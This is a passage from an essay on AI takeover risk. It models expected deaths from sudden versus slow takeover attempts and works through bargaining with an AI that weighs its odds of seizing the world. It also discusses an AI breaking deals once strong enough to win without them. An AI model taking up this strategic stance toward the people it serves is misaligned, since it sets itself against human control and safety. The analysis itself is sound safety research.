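That is plausible, but a slower takeover could also be bloodier. Let $s$ be the chance that an AI trying to take over gains a sudden decisive advantage, and $f$ the chance that it then kills most people. Otherwise it has to proceed slowly. People stop a slow attempt with probability $r$, and a slow attempt that succeeds kills most people with probability $g$. If failed attempts kill few people, the total chance that most people die is

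$$s f + (1-s)(1-r)g$$

Making sudden advantages rarer lowers this total only if $(1-r)g$ is less than $f$. Suppose $f$ is 50% and $g$ is higher, at 60%, because a weaker AI has to fight harder. People would then have to stop more than one slow attempt in six for the extra time to save lives on average. They would have to stop a larger share if failed attempts also killed many people, as Greenblatt thinks they could.

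The better version also assumes people would notice the early stages of a takeover. They might miss them, even if they could understand the method once someone explained it.

People would probably have more time if AI systems stayed near human ability for several years. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI progress is unlikely to pause for long at the level of the best human scientists. It predicts that weak AI systems will be better than people at some things and worse at others, and that strong ones will fall well outside the human range. If AI systems about as good as people at most computer-based work did exist for several years first, vastly superhuman systems would arrive in a very different world. People might have used the earlier systems to strengthen their defences, but they would also have come to depend on them.

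Bargaining needs more than time, because people must have something to offer. Imagine an AI with a 60% chance of taking over the world and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing. If it values each extra share of the world equally, it will refuse any deal that gives it less than 60%. But if the first share matters to it much more than the last, it may accept less to avoid the risk. For example, if the value it places on a share $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, it will accept any deal for which

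$$\sqrt{x} > 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad x > 0.36$$

If its chance of winning rises to 99%, even this cautious AI will demand about 98% of the world. People therefore have the most to gain from bargaining before any AI is confident of winning. This is why it matters whether decisive advantages arrive suddenly.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposed training AI systems to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and creating institutions that would let people make credible contracts with them. Such contracts would be hard to enforce, because people might switch an AI off once it had done its part, and an AI might break its promise once it was strong enough to win without a deal. Each side would have to trust the other to keep its word after the balance of power had changed.
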